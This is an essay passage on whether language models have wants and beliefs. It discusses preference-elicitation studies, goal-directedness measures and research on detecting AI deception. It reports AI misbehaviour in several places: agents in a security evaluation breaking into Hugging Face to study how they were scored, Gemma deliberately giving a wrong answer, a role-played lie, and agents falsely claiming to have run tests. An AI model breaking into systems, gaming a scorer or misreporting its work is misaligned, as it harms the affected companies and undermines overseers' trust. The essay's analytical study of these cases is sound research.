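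Jonathan Birch argues that the companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because nothing persists through the conversation in the right way. A data centre in Vancouver may process one reply and another in Virginia the next, and only the text of the conversation so far connects the two steps. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character is a pattern in the conversation, which different computers can continue, rather than something inside any one running model. On their view, if a user tells the assistant off for being condescending and it apologises more readily later on, the reprimand explains the change wherever the processing happened.

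Keeling and Street recognize that this argument could imply too many minds. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and her bard. Callum can predict the game well by asking what the queen wants, but he can do equally well by asking what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would behave. The second explanation requires two minds instead of four. It also covers moments when one player acts out of character and the other stops the game to complain. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has no mind of her own.

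Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because there is no Roberta behind it. Many copies of a model, or several different models, may produce one character's replies. They also cite Samuel Marks and colleagues (2026), who say that models outside the usual dialogue format behave much as they did before developers trained them to be assistants, and produce text that makes no psychological sense. But Keeling and Street don't think the user is making the character up, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with Wilson, his volleyball. If two people expected a chatbot to refuse a request, they would both find out if they were wrong, but nothing would correct their guesses about Wilson's opinions.

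The comparison with Wilson is convincing, but it shows only that there is something to predict. The case for attributing wants to the character depends on there being no better explanation, and researchers could still find one. If they found stable aims in the network that explained both what the assistant usually does and when it stops behaving like itself, the wants would belong to the network, by the same reasoning that ruled out the queen. Keeling and Street claim only that their view is plausible if interpretationism is true. Whose wants they are may also depend on the kind of conversation, because a trained assistant can play a pirate, and the assistant may then be related to the pirate as Roberta is to the queen.

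### Five hundred outcomes

In the largest of these preference tests, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a ranking behind language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked which outcome each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

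They then tried to summarise the answers with a utility function. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If a parrot has an average utility 1 higher than a goldfish, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

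Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer circular preferences, which appeared in less than 1 per cent of the triples sampled from the largest models. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge" as models grow. The models date from early 2025 or before and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers could still apply the method to any model.

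The method measures success by the norms of decision theory. Mazeika and colleagues call complete and transitive preferences coherent, and treat coherence as evidence that a model has values. But this kind of coherence is easy to achieve. If a ten-line program always chose the description with fewer letters, its choices would never form a cycle, yet nobody would say that it wanted short things to happen. Similarly, a theorem can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller.

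Some of the other tests would catch this program:

- *Gambles*: The larger the model, the closer the utility it gave a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came to the average utility of the results. The same was true when a model had to supply the odds itself, for instance when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by its individual candidates.
- *Means*: In 20 small scenarios, one situation was likelier than another to lead to a good outcome. Larger models tended to value situations according to where they led. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
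- *Free answers*: The models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Nothing in the letter-counting program would make it value a situation for what it leads to. Each of these tests compares a model with a rational agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, values means for their ends, or picks what it ranks highest. Passing several of them is much better evidence of something like wanting than transitivity alone. But the models were only answering questions, and a model might say it would save a certain painting because people usually say that. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect the cause is training on much the same text. Shared training text would also explain the results if the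 models were reporting a common opinion rather than a want of their own.

The test is also evidence about whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues sampled the answers independently. If each conversation is its own agent, as Goldstein suggests, the answers came from many different agents. Agents with different rankings could easily have produced circular results, as H did when H's ranking changed every morning. The largest models hardly ever produced such results, so the conversations must have had something in common. The trained assistant is the natural candidate, since it appears in all of them unless a user asks for someone else.

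### Ten lives for one

The most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people in different countries, and fitted a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that if someone asks the model directly, it may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

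This figure need not reflect a strong preference. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. Suppose that d is 0.69, a is 0.3, and the variances of any two outcomes add up to 1. The rate is then about ten to one, but the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 75 per cent of the time, which is also how often it would choose ten lives over one in the same country. These numbers are invented, but they show that an exchange rate can be large because a model's choices depend little on the number of people. An interpreter who attributed contempt for Americans to the model would miss the stranger fact that it would choose one life over ten in the same country a quarter of the time.

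The forced choice adds to the difficulty, because a model that valued all lives equally would still have to answer "A" or "B", and any slight habit could decide its answer. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options to cancel one such habit, favoring an option because of its position. A model that always chose the first option would therefore count as indifferent, much as Davidson and Suppes counted people who changed their minds. That interpretation may be right, but it is charitable, because the model's answers would show a perfectly regular preference for "A".

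Changing the format can matter more than changing the order. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the cultural values that leading models seemed to hold, and found that these varied greatly with how the questions were presented. Answers can be transitive within one format and still differ between formats, so this doesn't refute the finding about cycles. People can also choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected, and we still say that they want money. But we have other evidence of what people want, because we also see them spend their money, whereas the questionnaire was nearly the only evidence of GPT-4o's opinion of the Japanese.

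### Measuring how hard a system tries

Other researchers measure how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure close in spirit to Dennett's view, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it pursues a goal. They use the noisily rational model from reward inference. For a single choice among n options, the measure comes to

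average of log₂ P(a) − log₂(1/n),

where P(a) is the probability that the model gives to the option the system actually takes. The second term is the score for guessing at random. Suppose a robot chooses between oranges and apples, and we want to know how far it is aiming at oranges. If it always takes oranges, it scores 1 bit, the most possible with two options. If it takes them 73 per cent of the time, it scores about 0.16, and if it takes them half the time, it scores nothing.

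The rational benchmark here is the planner. This benchmark makes sense if we already have a goal in mind. If we search for the goal with the highest score, we meet Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because a robot with any fixed habit is perfectly directed at the goal of following that habit. MacDermott and colleagues allow the researcher to limit the set of possible goals in advance, but somebody then has to decide which goals are worth considering, as Lewis did when he ruled out a craving for mud.

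In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues gave language models a goal and measured how far the models used their abilities to achieve it. They tested each model on the parts of a task to find out what it could do. They then compared its performance on the whole task with what it should have achieved by using those abilities fully. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of this standard, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. Those models are now out of date, but the distinction between ability and effort is still useful.

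This benchmark is the norm of taking the means to one's ends, adjusted for ability. An assistant that can't tell oranges from apples doesn't violate the norm when it brings apples, but one that can tell them apart and doesn't look gets a lower score. This is very nearly Christiano's separation of motive from competence. But an assistant with a low score may want to bring oranges and be careless, like Stich's astronaut, or it may have another aim, such as finishing quickly. To tell which, we would have to see whether its lapses had a pattern. If it looked carefully whenever looking was quick, it was probably trying to save time.

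### Spies, insects and a model that thought it was Qwen

Knowing a system's beliefs and wants matters most when it may be hiding them. To test a detector for deception by AI models, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model was trying to deceive someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't have enough of these examples.

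Causing a false belief isn't enough to show an intention to deceive. A stick insect fools birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest seeing what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it is probably acting out of habit.

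This experiment relies on the assumption that a deceiver would act sensibly to get what it wants, since whining at somebody who has stopped believing you is pointless. Smith and colleagues reason similarly about Gemma, one of Google's models. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help him to build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plans. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive him, because a deceiver wouldn't have told him so. They think it may have wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction to give a letter. But they also mention that Gemma may have wanted to deceive him and been unable to stop itself from adding the explanation. The only reason to prefer the first account is the assumption that Gemma was fairly competent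 at getting what it wanted.

They take Dennett's view of attitudes, and describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two usually let us guess the third. They give three reasons why this is harder with language models than with people or animals:

- *Models' beliefs depend heavily on context.* A few words in a prompt may change what a model believes or set it playing a part, and the two are hard to tell apart.
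- *We don't know what models want.* We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from what it does. With a model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its desires.
- *In conversation, models don't act except by speaking.* We catch human liars by comparing what they say with what they do. If a model says one thing and later the opposite, it isn't obvious which of them it believes.

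Their own experiments illustrate the first reason. In one prompt from a set of tests called MASK, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents after a breach. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, which counts as a lie under the test's rules. But it also described its own rigid posture and racing heart, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it very often said an AI safety researcher. When they told models in such tests to stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to their real identity.

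Smith and colleagues then told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. After that, it was very difficult to get Gemini to say it was anything else without strong evidence or a trick. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, in which case it was honest when it said it was Qwen.

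These results also help us decide what to interpret. The secret agent resembles Roberta's queen. Attributing wants only to the agent doesn't explain why it disappears on request, but supposing that the assistant was playing a part because the user seemed to want a story does. The model that took itself for Qwen gave no such sign of playing a character. So we should probably attribute the statement about the documents to a character and the statement about Qwen to the assistant.

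The same choice determines how serious the first difficulty is. If we are interpreting the whole model, it believes that it is Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another, which looks like confusion. If each conversation is a separate agent, the two agents have different information and only one is wrong. This second interpretation removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't give researchers the examples they need. They had hoped to learn what a model believes in one conversation and then catch it saying the opposite in another, but on Goldstein's view the two conversations might not share any beliefs.

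The third difficulty is less serious for agents that write software or use other tools. Such an agent can tell its user that it has run the tests when the record shows that it hasn't. Smith and colleagues recommend studying agents for this reason, although they warn that behaviour outside the laboratory has more possible explanations. They also accept that, at present, a model's written reasoning often shows whether it intends to deceive. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone and then does so, its intention is generally clear. They don't expect this to last, because more capable models may deceive people without writing it down first.

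### A break-in and its motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a computer-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the evaluation scored the agents, rather than by stealing the answer keys.

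This is an attribution of motive to machines in earnest, and it has rivals. Each would lead us to expect different behaviour from an agent that pursued its end sensibly:

| What moved the agent | Where it would look | When it would have reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the answers | Wherever the answer keys might be | When it had copied them |
| Wanting to understand the scorer | The scoring program and examples of its verdicts | When it could predict its score |
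| Wanting to harm the company | Anything the company would miss | When it had done enough damage |
| Copying the other agents | Wherever they were looking | When they stopped |

METR looked at the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, each of which can be evidence of a motive in a different way. Inferring a motive from behaviour requires assuming that the agents took means to their ends. If they regularly acted against their own ends, an agent that spent hours studying the scorer might have wanted the answer keys all along. Written reasoning can state a purpose outright, so an investigator doesn't have to infer it from what the agent did. But a statement is evidence of a motive only if the agent tends to do what it says it intends to do, which is another form of coherence. Messages between agents can indicate a motive through the information an agent asks for. If an agent asks another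 how the scorer treats a blank answer, that information would help it understand the scorer but would hardly help it find a file to copy.

These assumptions don't make the inference weak. Investigators make the same ones about burglars, and an agent that can break into a company's systems has shown that it can fit means to *some* end. Anyone who rejected the assumptions would also have to stop describing the incident as an attack. The assumptions are also modest, because they require only that the agents were sensible about how to pursue their immediate aim. The agents could still have been foolish about nearly everything else, including the decision to break in.

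The finding does not establish the agents' further goals. The obvious reason to study a scorer is to get a higher score. Stealing the answers would also serve that goal, so the two motives may differ only in the means. The finding alone also does not settle whether the agents were trying to do what OpenAI wanted. An agent that believed OpenAI wanted the highest score by any method would be like Christiano's apple buyer, badly mistaken about what its principal wanted but still aligned with it, whereas an agent that went ahead knowing OpenAI would object would not be aligned. To tell these cases apart, we would want to know whether the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI and what they wrote about its wishes.

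Hundreds of agents took part, and they may not all have had the same motive. METR's word "primarily" allows for this. An agent that joined because others had joined might have had no view about the scorer. When we attribute a motive to a human crowd, we also usually mean that most of the people, or those who started it, had that motive.

### When the answers don't fit together

Suppose an assistant tells us in the morning that it would rather bring H oranges than apples, and in the afternoon that it would rather bring apples. It may have no wants about fruit, or its wants may have changed, or our question may be a bad way of finding out. We can't tell which from these two answers, but we can with further tests.

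The easiest thing to check is how the question is worded. If an AI assistant asked to choose between fruits always picks the one mentioned first, its answers are no evidence of which fruit it wants. It might still bring back oranges every time someone sends it to the shop, and then it would be perverse to deny that it wants to. When answers and actions conflict, the actions are usually better evidence, because the assistant has to keep adjusting them to get a result, whereas it answers a questionnaire item with a single letter and has no occasion to correct it.

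If the order makes no difference, we can ask whether the answers are consistent within a conversation. An assistant that prefers oranges throughout a conversation, gives reasons for it and goes past the apples to get them has a want for as long as that conversation lasts. If it prefers apples just as steadily in the next one, Goldstein would say that these are two agents, and someone who interprets the whole model would say that its wants are unstable. H may not care which of them is right, because H needs a product that does what H wants in every conversation, and this one doesn't on either interpretation.

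The last possibility is that we vary the order, the wording and the conversation, watch what the assistant does in the shop, and still can't predict its next choice better than chance. On the constitutive reading, it then has no wants about fruit. It may still have other wants, since a system with no preference between apples and oranges can work steadily at fixing software. Incoherent answers to a questionnaire about parrots and elections are no evidence against those other wants.

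Someone who accepts only the evidential reading could answer that the want exists but never shows in behavior. We can look for such a want inside a machine, though not inside a patient. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to read a model's utilities from its internal activity, and these programs worked better on larger models, whose choices were also more coherent. Suppose such a program found a neat ranking of fruits inside our random assistant, with oranges at the top. Unless that ranking at least guided what the assistant learned, as Schroeder's theory of desire requires, it would be hard to say why the ranking represented what the assistant wanted rather than what it believed people like.
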